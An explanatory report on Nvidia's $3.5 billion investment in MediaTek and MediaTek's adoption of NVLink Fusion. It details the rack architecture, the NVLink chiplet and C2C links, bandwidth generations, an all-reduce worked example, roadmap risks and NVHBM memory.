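# Nvidia's $3.5 billion investment in MediaTek and MediaTek's adoption of NVLink Fusion

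## What Nvidia and MediaTek announced

On August 31, 2026, Nvidia, the American company that sells most of the world's AI chips, announced that it had invested $3.5 billion in MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer best known for smartphone processors. Nvidia bought convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can later exchange for shares in the borrower at a preset price. In a joint press release, *NVIDIA and MediaTek Deepen Long-Standing Partnership* (Nvidia, 2026), the companies also described plans to work together on AI infrastructure, local AI computing and automotive technology.

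For AI infrastructure, which here means data centers, MediaTek will offer NVLink Fusion to the companies it designs custom AI chips for. NVLink Fusion is a set of Nvidia parts and designs that lets other companies' chips work inside Nvidia's data center racks. For local AI computing, Nvidia and MediaTek will keep developing RTX Spark and DGX Spark, two lines of chips for consumer PCs, developers' machines and workstations. The automotive work combines MediaTek's car chips with Nvidia's graphics and AI technology.

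MediaTek raised $3.9 billion from the bonds, the largest such offering by a Taiwanese company, as Chang and Kao (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests US$3.5B in MediaTek's record US$3.9B bond offering*. Nvidia supplied about nine-tenths of that, and the other investors included Alphabet, Google's parent company. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, relays a report in the newspaper *Commercial Times* that the deal was Nvidia's first investment in a company listed in Taiwan. In the Reuters report *Nvidia invests $3.5 billion in MediaTek convertible bonds*, Rooprai (2026) wrote that the deal could add to investors' worries about circular financing, in which a supplier funds companies that then buy, or help to sell, its products.

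### The two companies

Nvidia became known for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Video games and the neural networks behind modern AI both need this kind of arithmetic. The company now also sells complete racks of equipment, along with the networks and software that run them. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data center products accounted for 93% of revenue.

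On November 12, 2026, Nvidia announced the resignation of Jensen Huang, the founder who spoke for the company in the August announcement. It made its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive. The new chair of the board, Harvey Jones, said at the time that customer commitments and product plans should continue without interruption.

MediaTek was founded in 1997 and says its technology goes into more than 2 billion devices a year. Its main product is the system-on-chip (SoC), which puts processor cores, memory control and other functions on one piece of silicon. In *MediaTek, Qualcomm shift focus to cloud AI as smartphones stall*, Liu (2026) describes MediaTek and its American rival Qualcomm as the two leading makers of smartphone SoCs.

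Phones are now the weaker part of MediaTek's business. The company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was NT$168.1 billion, or about $5.25 billion, according to *MediaTek's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026). Phone chips brought in 37% of that, and their revenue was down 17% from a year earlier. Products for tablets, PCs, cars, televisions and other devices brought in 58%, and power-management chips the remaining 5%. S&P Global (2026) links the phone decline to a worldwide memory shortage, explaining that memory makers have given priority to AI data centers, which has raised the cost of building a phone and held back production. The AI boom is also creating a new business for MediaTek, which shipped its first custom AI accelerator in September 2026.

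The investment is much larger relative to MediaTek's business than to Nvidia's. Nvidia earns $3.5 billion in revenue in under three days, while the same sum is two-thirds of MediaTek's quarterly revenue and about four times its quarterly profit.

Both companies are "fabless", meaning they design chips and pay others to manufacture them, chiefly TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the world's largest contract chipmaker. They bring to the partnership designs, engineers and a claim on their suppliers' scarce capacity, which costs money to secure. MediaTek was already preparing to raise money for its data center business a month before Nvidia's investment was announced. On July 31, MediaTek (2026) told investors that its board had approved a financing budget of $5 billion, partly to secure supplies and partly to expand from AI chips into full systems.

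### What is inside an AI rack

Nvidia's NVL72 rack illustrates most of what the two companies are trying to combine. It is a tall cabinet whose stacked trays hold 72 GPUs and central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that prepare data and direct the GPUs' work. Other trays hold switches, and cables connect every GPU to them so that any GPU can send data to any other.

The connections matter because a large AI model does not fit on one chip. Engineers split it across many chips, and each computes part of a result. The chips must exchange these parts before the next step can begin, and they do this many times for every word the model produces. If the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle while they wait for data.

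The scale-up network consists of the very fast links within a rack, or a small group of racks, that make the accelerators work as one machine. Nvidia's version is NVLink, which other companies may build into their chips only with Nvidia's agreement. A slower scale-out network joins many such machines across a data center. When it introduced NVLink Fusion, Nvidia (2025) gave speeds of 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU on NVLink and up to 800 gigabits per second on the scale-out network. A byte is eight bits, and the NVLink figure counts traffic in both directions, so NVLink carries roughly nine times as much data each way.

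The 72 accelerators in the cabinet could be XPUs instead of Nvidia's own chips. An XPU is a custom AI accelerator designed for one company's workloads. The usual buyers are hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. An XPU has no NVLink connection of its own, so NVLink Fusion supplies one in a chiplet, a small piece of silicon made separately and then joined to others in one package. The customer's computing silicon and Nvidia's chiplet sit side by side in a package that looks like one chip from the outside.

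Nvidia can still supply much of the rest of the rack. Marvell, an American chip company with a similar agreement, says Nvidia provides the CPUs, network cards, data-processing units, NVLink interconnect and switches for the wider network around a custom XPU.

A hyperscaler rarely does all the work on an XPU itself. It knows its own software and can decide what the chip should compute, but it hires a design partner to connect the chip to memory and the network, create a physical layout that a factory can produce, and manage packaging, testing and supply. MediaTek is the design partner here, and it told investors in July that the job also includes coordinating supplies of memory and of the substrates on which chips sit.

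### Why hyperscalers want their own chips

MediaTek says the demand comes from customers who want more performance per dollar of total cost and per watt. A GPU has to suit thousands of buyers with different programs, but a company that runs a few kinds of model on an enormous scale can leave out of its chips whatever those models don't use. A small saving per chip adds up over hundreds of thousands of chips.

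Price is probably part of it too. Nvidia's gross margin in the latest quarter was about 75%, so goods it sold for a dollar cost about 25 cents to make. MediaTek's was about 46%. The comparison is rough, because both figures cover everything the companies sell and MediaTek has not published a margin for AI accelerators. A hyperscaler also has to pay for a design long before the first chip arrives, and write or adapt software for it. Still, a buyer with enough volume has a reason to look for a cheaper supplier than Nvidia.

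Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue last quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia loses a sale when one of these buyers uses an XPU for a job that a GPU would otherwise have done. If the XPU goes into a rack with another company's network, Nvidia can also lose sales of CPUs, switches and network cards.

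Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers are still rising despite the threat. The growth rates in the same summary imply that hyperscalers spent about 70% more with Nvidia than a year earlier, while its other data center customers spent nearly three times as much. Custom chips may partly explain the difference, but smaller cloud companies have also been growing fast from a low base, so the cause is unclear from these figures. MediaTek, which has a commercial interest in a high estimate, expects the market for custom AI chips that it can serve to reach $80 billion in 2027. That would be large enough to matter to Nvidia, though it is less than Nvidia's data center business now takes in every three months.

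Given this, NVLink Fusion makes sense for Nvidia. It gives up a GPU sale it might have lost anyway, but keeps a share of the spending on everything around the XPU. It also keeps the customer's data centers on its rack design, which makes it easy to put GPUs in the next rack.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

When Nvidia introduced NVLink Fusion at the Computex trade fair in Taipei on May 18, 2025, it named MediaTek among the program's first adopters, together with Marvell, Alchip, Astera Labs, Synopsys and Cadence. It described design services from all six as "available now". In August 2026, Nvidia and MediaTek announced that MediaTek "will adopt" NVLink Fusion, although Nvidia had already named it as an adopter 15 months earlier. They did not identify any XPU that had come out of the earlier arrangement.

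In 2025 Nvidia presented NVLink Fusion mainly as a way to connect other companies' processors to its own network and racks. The 2026 platform has three named parts: the NVLink chiplet; NVLink-C2C, a short-range link between an XPU and a CPU; and NVHBM, Nvidia's version of the stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator. The 2025 announcement did not include custom memory. Nvidia says it has already tested the parts together as a system, so that customers can concentrate on their own computing silicon.

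MediaTek committed to offering this whole platform to its customers as a foundation for their designs. Customers who use it have less to engineer and less that can go wrong late in a project, but they become dependent on Nvidia. The companies promise that chips on the platform can "evolve alongside future NVIDIA architectures", and a customer that accepts the offer ties its own schedule to Nvidia's for both memory and networking.

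The investment was the other new element, although Nvidia had made a similar one before. It had invested $2 billion in Marvell, which competes with MediaTek for custom chip work, as part of a partnership that also uses NVLink Fusion. MediaTek is therefore not Nvidia's only design partner. Blackwood notes that MediaTek also supports UALink, a rival way to connect accelerators, so it is not tied to Nvidia's network.

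### What the companies committed to

Nvidia's purchase of the bonds was the only completed step in the announcement. MediaTek committed to offering the NVLink Fusion platform, which does not guarantee that customers will buy it. The companies said they would continue their existing work on PCs and cars over several generations of products, without giving dates for future ones. They announced the investment and MediaTek's adoption of the platform together but did not describe either as a condition of the other.

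The remaining claims are expectations that customers will bring XPUs to market faster, development will become simpler and performance will improve. The companies named no XPU customer, gave no number of chips and set no date for a first product. They referred only to "hyperscalers, cloud service providers and frontier model developers", which covers nearly everyone who might want such a chip.

Both companies attached legal notices to this effect. MediaTek stated that nothing in the release counted as a revenue or earnings forecast under Taiwanese law, and that it gave no assurance that the collaboration would meet any of its objectives. It listed risks including that customers might not accept its designs in time and that it might not get enough manufacturing capacity. Nvidia classed its statements about the partnership's benefits as forward-looking, a category that American securities law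 shields from some lawsuits if the company warns of the risks. It warned, among other things, that it might not realize the benefits of its investments. Listed companies publish such notices routinely, so they are not a sign of private doubt, but they do show which statements investors cannot treat as promises.

Results from the data center part of the deal are probably years away. MediaTek had already built its first AI accelerator by July 2026, so revenue from that chip does not result from the August agreement. Its second was well into development by then, and MediaTek does not expect to produce it in high volume until the first quarter of 2028. A customer that began an XPU on the new platform in the autumn of 2026 would be unlikely to finish much sooner. Nvidia's parts list also suggests a long wait, since it pairs the XPUs with a CPU called Rosa, while the racks Nvidia was shipping in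 November 2026 use one called Vera.

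## How NVLink Fusion connects a custom chip to Nvidia's racks

Data passes from an XPU's computing silicon to the NVLink Fusion chiplet beside it, then through an Nvidia switch and into another XPU through a second chiplet. Nvidia described this path to network engineers in August 2025, in the talk *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion* (Nvidia, 2025).

### From one XPU to another

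NVLink is a load/store network, so a chip can read from or write to another chip's memory by address, much as it uses its own. If 72 XPUs in one rack are running a single model and one needs a partial result that another has finished, software doesn't have to wrap the data in a message for a program at the other end to unpack.

The XPU's designer decides which parts of the chip can access remote memory. The simpler choice is to give access only to the direct memory access (DMA) engines, which copy blocks of data while the processors do other work. The designer can also let the processing elements, which do the arithmetic, read and write remote memory directly. This takes more design work but probably suits small, frequent transfers better, because the chip doesn't have to set up a copy first.

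The data then crosses a die-to-die link from the compute die to the NVLink Fusion chiplet. In 2025 Nvidia said this link was UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express), an open standard for joining chiplets in one package. Nvidia and MediaTek did not name the link in their August 2026 announcement, but ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA and Mediatek Ink $3.5B Investment Deal, Accelerate NVLink Fusion Adoption* also describes a chiplet attached by UCIe. The link must carry data at least as fast as the chiplet sends it out of the package, or it becomes the bottleneck.

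The link follows the UCIe standard only in its lower layers, which cover the electrical signals and the reliable delivery of data between the two dies. Above those layers, Nvidia uses a protocol it calls "CHI-like", after the Coherent Hub Interface that the chip designer Arm created to connect processors and memory inside a chip. A translation stage in the chiplet turns requests in this protocol into NVLink packets. These go out through circuits called SerDes (serializer/deserializers), which convert data into very fast streams of bits and back.

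Nvidia says the chiplet can use either electrical or photonic links outside the package. The NVL72 rack uses copper cables. With fifth-generation NVLink, each accelerator has 18 links, one to each of 18 switch chips. Each link carries 100 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, for a total of 1.8 terabytes per second per accelerator. Every switch chip has 72 ports, one for each accelerator, so data passes through only one switch between accelerators. The chiplet at the destination then reverses the translation, and the data goes into the second XPU's memory.

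The switches let any two chips communicate at full speed, because an accelerator can use all 18 of its links to reach the same chip. Engineers can also wire four accelerators directly to one another, but each then has to split its links among the other three, which leaves only a third of its bandwidth for each.

Nvidia's switches also do some arithmetic, using a technology called SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol). A switch can add up numbers from many accelerators and return the total, so the accelerators don't have to pass all the numbers among themselves. The switch can also copy one accelerator's data to many others.

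| Part | Job | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die | Runs the customer's calculations | The customer designs it; MediaTek prepares it for manufacture |
| UCIe interface on the compute die | Passes data to the chiplet | The customer and MediaTek |
| NVLink Fusion chiplet | Translates between the XPU and NVLink | Nvidia |
| Copper or photonic links | Carry data between packages and switches | Nvidia's designs |
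| NVLink switches | Route data and add up results | Nvidia |
| CPU | Prepares data and directs the XPUs | Nvidia or another company |
| Rack, power and cooling | House and run the trays | Nvidia's existing rack suppliers |
| Scale-out cards and switches | Connect the rack to other racks | Nvidia or another company |

### Why the chiplet is a closed part

Nvidia supplies the XPU's NVLink connection as a finished piece of silicon. Chip companies often license a connection as a design instead, which the buyer builds into its own silicon. ServeTheHome calls the central parts of NVLink a "black box" because the customer integrates them without receiving the design.

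Nvidia gives performance and ease of integration as its reasons, and the engineering case is good. Engineers have to tune fast SerDes circuits to a particular manufacturing process, so a customer using a different process would have to adapt and retest a licensed design. A chiplet can stay on the process Nvidia chose for it, whatever process the customer uses for the compute die.

The arrangement also lets Nvidia sell a part for every XPU on the network without revealing enough about NVLink for a customer to build a compatible switch. Because the closed chiplet works only with Nvidia's switches, it helps keep Nvidia's equipment in systems that use other chips instead of its GPUs. Anton Shilov sees this as an aim of the deal in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek*.

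Nvidia does license NVLink-C2C, the short link between neighboring chips, as a design that other companies can build into their own processors. But it does not open up the link to the switches, where it has the most to lose from a compatible product.

Nvidia says customers keep some freedom because UCIe is an open standard and they can choose other ways to connect their XPUs on current or future platforms. A customer could fit another company's chiplet to the same kind of physical link, but Nvidia has adapted the protocol above that link for NVLink. To switch, the customer would need logic for a second protocol on the compute die, and would have to package, test and program a different product. A customer that wants the option to switch should probably plan for it before finishing the compute die.

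### What the XPU's designer still has to build

The customer is still responsible for the parts that give the XPU its value: the arithmetic units, the memory on the compute die and the internal network that joins them. It also has to connect that network to the UCIe interface and decide how the chip will address memory on other XPUs. For stacked memory, it can use standard parts or NVHBM.

As the design partner, MediaTek handles the physical design and packaging, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA MediaTek Partnership Deepens With $3.5 Billion Investment*. MediaTek still has to do this work when it uses Nvidia's chiplet, and it has more connections to test when a package contains more dies.

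NVLink Fusion saves more work at the rack level. Nvidia's *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory*, published a week before the MediaTek announcement, lists tasks that Nvidia says XPU teams often underestimate. They include finding and testing a scale-up network, designing trays for the processors and switches, and designing a rack with its power and cooling. NVLink Fusion customers can start from Nvidia's network, trays and rack. They still have to fit their package within the tray's limits on size, power and heat, and write most of the software that runs on the chip.

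### NVLink-C2C

NVLink-C2C (chip-to-chip) connects chips over a short distance, on one board or in one package, without sending data through an NVLink switch. In an XPU system, it mainly connects the XPU to the CPU beside it. Nvidia and MediaTek say it can connect XPUs to Nvidia's Rosa CPUs and to "other compatible processors", and ServeTheHome says it can also link several XPUs. The two companies already use C2C inside GB10, the chip they designed together for small AI computers.

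The connection is coherent, so the hardware keeps the chips' copies of the same data consistent. If the CPU changes a value that the accelerator has also stored, the accelerator does not keep using the old value. According to Nvidia, a custom CPU and an Nvidia GPU joined by C2C can each use all of the other's memory. The GPU can therefore keep data in the CPU's larger memory when its own is full, without a program copying everything back and forth.

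C2C has a bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second in Nvidia's Grace CPUs, counting both directions. The newer Vera CPU doubles that to 1.8 terabytes per second, the hardware news site TechPowerUp reported when Nvidia unveiled it. An accelerator with fifth-generation NVLink has the same bandwidth as Vera's C2C, but can use it to reach every other accelerator in the rack, whereas C2C connects a CPU to neighboring chips.

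The usual alternative to C2C is PCIe, the standard connection inside most computers. Nvidia's rack plans allow either, but the company says C2C is up to six times as energy-efficient. The advantage should matter most when the CPU and the accelerator constantly exchange work, such as when an AI agent keeps stopping to run programs.

The choice of CPU has widened since the program began. CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Offering To Build Semi-Custom AI Systems With Hyperscalers* reported that at the launch in May 2025, customers could pair Nvidia GPUs with a custom CPU or Nvidia CPUs with a custom accelerator. Three months later, Yang (2025) reported in *NVIDIA explains that NVLink Fusion is not limited to NVIDIA products* that customers could combine a third-party CPU with a third-party accelerator (XPU). Nvidia would then earn money from the chiplet, the switches and any other Nvidia products the customer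 chose.

### The MGX rack and the network around it

MGX, Nvidia's modular rack design, is available through the Open Compute Project, where data center companies share hardware designs. The NVL72 version has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. Each compute tray holds four accelerators and two CPUs, and each switch tray holds two switch chips. In the NVLink Fusion version, the customer can substitute its own CPUs and accelerators.

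Nvidia's reference compute trays are entirely liquid-cooled and have no fans, cables or hoses inside. Operators can remove a tray for repair while the rest of the rack keeps running. An XPU customer can buy from the companies that already make these racks for Nvidia. Jack Luoh of Quanta, one of those manufacturers, said that machines do almost all the assembly of the current Vera Rubin racks and that XPU racks could reuse most of the investment in that automation.

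A common rack also lets a hyperscaler begin building a data center before its XPU is ready. Power supplies, cooling and floor plans take a long time to arrange, and a delay to the XPU could leave a finished building empty. Vince Hu, who runs MediaTek's data center business, said customers can deploy racks with Nvidia GPUs and develop their XPUs at a different pace. This also makes Nvidia's GPUs the obvious substitute if the XPU is late or performs worse than expected.

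Customers have more choice outside the rack. Nvidia offers ConnectX network cards, BlueField data-processing units for storage and security, and scale-out switches for Ethernet (Spectrum-X), the most common networking standard, and InfiniBand (Quantum), a rival designed for supercomputers. But Nvidia says NVLink Fusion works with any network card, data-processing unit or scale-out switch, so a hyperscaler can keep a data center network it has spent years developing and use Nvidia's network only inside the rack.

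### Bandwidth and domain size

An NVLink domain is the group of accelerators that can reach one another over NVLink. Nvidia normally states NVLink bandwidth as a total for both directions, while network companies normally state a scale-out link's speed in one direction. The table gives both figures for NVLink, in terabytes per second per accelerator.

| NVLink generation | Nvidia hardware | Both directions | One direction | Accelerators per domain |
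|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Blackwell | 1.8 | 0.9 | 72 |
| 6 | Vera Rubin, 2026 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 72 |
| 7 | Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027 | 3.6 to 5.4 | 1.8 to 2.7 | 72 or 144; 576 in small test volumes |
| 8 | Feynman, planned for 2028 | No figure on Nvidia's 2025 roadmap | No figure on Nvidia's 2025 roadmap | 72, 144 or up to 1,152 |

Nvidia gives the sixth generation a combined 260 terabytes per second across its 72 accelerators.

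The range for the seventh generation comes from two sources that disagree. Nvidia's August 2025 roadmap listed the chiplet at 5.4 terabytes per second. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated 14.4 terabits per second in one direction for each Rubin Ultra GPU, or 3.6 terabytes per second in both. It seems more likely that Nvidia changed its plan, though the chiplet could in principle be faster than the GPU's own connection. The analysts were also unsure about the switch. They expected it to have twice the bandwidth of the sixth-generation switch, but evidence from suppliers pointed to the same bandwidth.

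Nvidia has used the name NVL144 for two different racks. In 2025 it named racks by the number of individual pieces of GPU silicon, and the rack it then called NVL144 appears to be the one it now calls NVL72, since both have a total bandwidth of 260 terabytes per second. NVL144 now refers to a denser rack with 144 complete GPU packages.

Domains of more than 144 accelerators need optical links. Copper is cheaper, but very fast electrical signals fade within a short distance, so Nvidia packs its accelerators close together. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to use copper within each rack and optical links between racks, which would join eight racks of 72 accelerators into a domain of 576, or eight racks of 144 into one of 1,152. They note some disagreement over the largest system, which Jensen Huang told financial analysts would be entirely optical.

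A larger domain helps because current models often consist of many "experts", sub-networks that sit on different accelerators and handle different pieces of text. Nvidia compared its GB300 NVL72 rack with B300 systems that lack the 72-GPU network, both running the DeepSeek-V4-Pro model. The rack produced more than ten times as much text per GPU when each user received between 70 and 100 tokens (pieces of words) per second. This is Nvidia's own benchmark, and the company highlights the gap at these speeds, in the middle of the range. The benchmark also used GPUs and software that Nvidia had developed together, so it doesn't show how much an XPU would gain.

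### A worked example

Accelerators often exchange data through an all-reduce. Each accelerator starts with its own list of numbers, and each one ends with the sum of all the lists. In training, for example, each chip works out corrections to the model from different data, and an all-reduce combines them.

One method arranges the accelerators in a ring. With 72 accelerators, each divides its list into 72 pieces. At every step, each accelerator passes one piece to the next, which adds its own numbers to that piece. After 71 steps, each accelerator holds one finished piece of the sum. The finished pieces then go around the ring for another 71 steps until every accelerator has all of them.

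Each accelerator therefore sends 142 pieces, or slightly less than twice its original list. The time is approximately:

time ≈ 2(N−1)/N × S/B

Here N is the number of accelerators, S is the size of each accelerator's list and B is the bandwidth at which each accelerator can send. B has to be the one-way figure because each accelerator sends to one neighbor while receiving from the other. Using Nvidia's two-way figure would make NVLink look twice as fast as it is.

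A one-gigabyte list holds 500 million numbers at two bytes each. With 72 accelerators, 2(N−1)/N is 1.97, so each accelerator sends 1.97 gigabytes. Sixth-generation NVLink sends 1,800 gigabytes per second in one direction, so the exchange takes about 1.1 milliseconds. Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network card, from the same generation, runs at 1,600 gigabits per second, or 200 gigabytes per second. If each accelerator has that much scale-out bandwidth, the exchange takes about 9.9 milliseconds. At the previous generation's 800 gigabits per second, it takes about 19.7 milliseconds.

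Nvidia has doubled the speed of both links, so NVLink keeps the ninefold advantage it had in the previous generation. The number of accelerators hardly affects the result once there are more than a few, because 2(N−1)/N never exceeds 2.

The formula covers the time needed to push data through the links but leaves out latency, the delay before each transfer arrives. If each of the 142 steps had a delay of one microsecond, a figure assumed only to show the scale, the delays would total 0.14 milliseconds and add about 13% to the time of the one-gigabyte exchange over NVLink. For a one-megabyte exchange, the formula gives about one microsecond, so the delays would take more than a hundred times as long as the transfer. Small exchanges are common when a model is answering users, so engineers use methods with fewer steps for them. Nvidia says that transfers between XPUs over NVLink have a third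 of the latency of alternatives based on off-the-shelf Ethernet, but it doesn't specify the products or the conditions of the comparison.

It also leaves out the arithmetic the switches can do. When the switches add up the lists, each accelerator sends its list once and receives the total once, at the same time. The one-gigabyte exchange could then take as little as 0.56 milliseconds, about half as long as the ring. Nvidia appears to count this saving when it lists the fifth-generation rack at 130 terabytes per second for ordinary exchanges and 260 for all-reduce. The sixth-generation rack is also listed at 260, but that figure is its total bandwidth.

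Chips can also calculate while they communicate. If an XPU has 10 milliseconds of other work that doesn't depend on the sum, even the 9.9-millisecond exchange adds almost no time, and a faster link helps little. This is one reason a ninefold advantage in bandwidth doesn't make the whole system nine times as fast. Nvidia estimates that doubling NVLink bandwidth raises a rack's performance by 30% to 40%.

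### Software for other companies' chips

The hardware connection needs software that can use it. For exchanges such as all-reduce, Nvidia mainly uses NCCL (the Nvidia Collective Communications Library), an open-source library that detects how the chips are connected and selects a route and a method. PyTorch and other widely used AI programs already work with it. In its 2025 talk, Nvidia showed a version with one layer of code for its GPUs and another for XPUs, along with tools for managing and testing the network.

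The same plan included a driver and computing software specific to the XPU. A customer will probably have to write these itself, since only it knows the chip in detail. It also needs a compiler to turn AI programs into instructions for its processor. A company designing its first XPU lacks much of this software, unlike hyperscalers that have already developed several generations of their own chips.

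Nvidia also says it has spent ten years tuning NCCL and using it in production, but nearly all of that experience comes from GPUs. An XPU can use the same methods, but the best settings depend on how quickly a chip can start a transfer and how much of its capacity communication takes up. Number formats could also cause trouble. The fifth-generation switches can add numbers in several formats between 8 and 32 bits long, but an XPU that uses any other format would have to convert the numbers first or add them itself, which gives up some of the advantage of Nvidia's network.

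### Can XPUs and GPUs share a domain?

A customer might want to put XPUs and Nvidia GPUs in the same NVLink domain to split the work of answering a question with a large model. Reading the input needs a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer depends more on fast memory. Using a different kind of chip for each job would require passing large amounts of data between the chips.

Nvidia says customers can use XPUs and GPUs in the same data center, with the same rack design, power, cooling and management. It also says XPU systems integrate with its "GPU rack-scale systems", which suggests that XPUs and GPUs sit in separate racks and exchange data over the scale-out network. In its 2025 diagrams, Nvidia labeled the accelerator positions "Rubin/XPU", which could mean either that one rack can hold both or that a customer fills the whole rack with one or the other.

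Mixing XPUs and GPUs in one NVLink domain looks technically possible. Nvidia plans to connect its own LP40, a non-GPU chip specialized for running models, to its GPUs over NVLink in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). But Nvidia controls the design and software of both those chips, and it has less reason to do the same work for a competitor's XPU. Until Nvidia states that XPUs and GPUs can share a domain, a customer should assume that traffic between them will use the scale-out network, which has about a ninth of NVLink's bandwidth.

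### Dependence on Nvidia's schedule

Nvidia aims to release a new generation of NVLink every year, and its roadmap pairs each chiplet generation with a new switch. A custom chip usually takes more than a year to develop, so the customer has to choose an NVLink generation well before it can buy the finished parts, and a delay at Nvidia can delay the XPU.

One example of the risk is Kyber, the denser rack design that holds 144 accelerators and that Nvidia had planned for 2027. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported a delay of more than 12 months (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, 2026). The reported cause was the midplane, a large circuit board that replaces many of the cables between accelerators and switches (James, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, 2026). James adds that Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap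 design after customers objected to it.

*Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reported that Nvidia denied the delay and that sources among Taiwanese suppliers did not expect it to change Nvidia's chip plans. A week later, Nvidia said its "roadmap is intact". *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huang promised large numbers of Vera Rubin machines but did not address the Kyber rumors. If SemiAnalysis is right, a customer that designed an XPU for 144-accelerator domains in 2027 would have to wait or settle for the existing 72-accelerator rack.

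Because the NVLink circuits are on a separate chiplet, a customer could in principle keep its compute die and replace only the chiplet when a new NVLink generation arrives. The customer would still have to repeat the packaging and testing, and a compute die whose UCIe interface was designed for sixth-generation speeds might not be able to use all of a later chiplet's bandwidth.

### The generation that the deal points to

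Rosa, the CPU that Nvidia and MediaTek named in their announcement, is the best clue to when the first products might arrive. Nvidia added Rosa to its roadmap in March 2026 as the companion to Feynman, the GPU generation planned for 2028. In July, Nvidia confirmed that Rosa would succeed Vera as its CPU and use a new core called Rigel. Rubin Ultra, the GPU generation before Feynman, still uses Vera, so a system with Rosa CPUs would arrive in 2028 or later.

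Two other parts of the platform fit that date. Nvidia plans to introduce NVLink switches with built-in optics in the Feynman generation, though small test systems are expected earlier. The MediaTek announcement lists photonic links as an option. Feynman GPUs will also use customized high-bandwidth memory, and NVHBM would bring a version of it to XPUs.

The companies have not ruled out earlier hardware. NVLink-C2C also works with other compatible processors, and a week before the announcement Nvidia described XPUs connected to Vera CPUs and sixth-generation NVLink. A MediaTek customer with a design already under way might be able to use those parts. For a customer starting from the full platform, 2028 is the earliest likely date, and it depends on a roadmap that could change. Patel and colleagues thought changes to the largest Feynman system were "highly likely".

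## How NVHBM moves the memory controller off the custom chip

The platform MediaTek will offer also includes NVHBM, Nvidia's version of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds an AI model while the accelerator runs it. Nvidia announced NVHBM on August 26, 2026, five days before the MediaTek deal. Its main change is to move the memory controller, the circuit that manages reading and writing, into the memory stack. The controller normally takes up space on the XPU.

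### An ordinary HBM stack

An HBM stack consists of thin layers of DRAM, the same basic kind of memory that PCs use, with vertical wires running through them. The Micron stack that TechInsights took apart for *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* had 12 layers. The base die, at the bottom of the stack, connects the layers to components outside it. The stack usually sits next to the accelerator's compute die on an interposer, a sheet of silicon with very fine wiring that joins the two.

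The compute die needs two circuits to use this memory, a controller and a physical interface (PHY). The controller turns requests for data into DRAM commands, sets the order in which requests are handled, and refreshes the memory cells, which would otherwise lose their contents. The PHY exchanges electrical signals with a matching PHY on the base die.

Because one company makes the stack and another designs the accelerator, they need an agreed connection, which the standards body JEDEC defines. In HBM4, the current generation, this connection is 2,048 bits wide and has 32 channels, according to Sean's *HBM3E vs HBM4* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) describes a very wide and relatively slow interface as the drawback of having a standard. The interface's wires take up space on the compute die, mostly along its edges.

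The next generation, HBM4E, transfers data faster over each pin. SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, says its samples reach up to 16 gigabits per second per pin, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix ships samples of 12-layer next-gen HBM4E* (2026). Over 2,048 bits, that is about 4.1 terabytes per second. *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a similar bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second per stack, and a capacity of 48 gigabytes.

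### What Nvidia changes

With NVHBM, the XPU sends its request over a short link to the stack, and an Nvidia controller in the base die issues the DRAM commands and returns the data. The XPU keeps only its end of the link, which is smaller than a standard PHY. The link doesn't have to follow the JEDEC standard, so Nvidia can use fewer wires and run them faster. Nvidia has not published the link's width or speed. If the link had a third as many data wires as HBM4E, each wire would have to run almost four times as fast for the link to carry 30% more data.

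AMD has already moved memory controllers off the main die in its Radeon RX 7900 XTX graphics card, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils NVHBM Memory To Turbocharge AI Chip Speeds By 30%* points out. AMD's controller dies connected to memory elsewhere on the card, whereas NVHBM stacks the memory on top of the controller.

This depends on a recent change in how base dies are made. Up to HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, memory makers produced them with the same processes as DRAM, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Diverge on HBM Base Die* (2025). Those base dies did little more than pass signals through. For HBM4, TrendForce reports, SK Hynix and Samsung turned to logic processes, which are meant for processors and can fit a controller into the space. But the controller now gives off heat underneath the DRAM, which needs more frequent refreshing when it is hot, so cooling is probably one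 of the harder parts of the design.

### Nvidia's figures

Nvidia's announcement and its technical post compare NVHBM with standard HBM4E.

| Measure | Nvidia's claim | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | Up to 30% more | Each stack |
| Memory power | About 15% less | The HBM, not the whole XPU |
| Interface area | Up to 67% less | The PHY and supporting circuits |
| Area for computing | Up to 25% more | The XPU's compute die |
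| Overall performance | 30% more | Each XPU, on workloads Nvidia does not name |

News outlets give both 25% and 30% for the computing area because Nvidia's technical post contains both. StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack* repeats the two figures side by side. The better figure is 25%, which Nvidia uses in the announcement and in the technical post's table and closing summary. The 30% comes from the post's text about a diagram that shows the compute die expanding into space the memory interface no longer needs. The higher figure may include that expansion, but Nvidia doesn't explain the difference.

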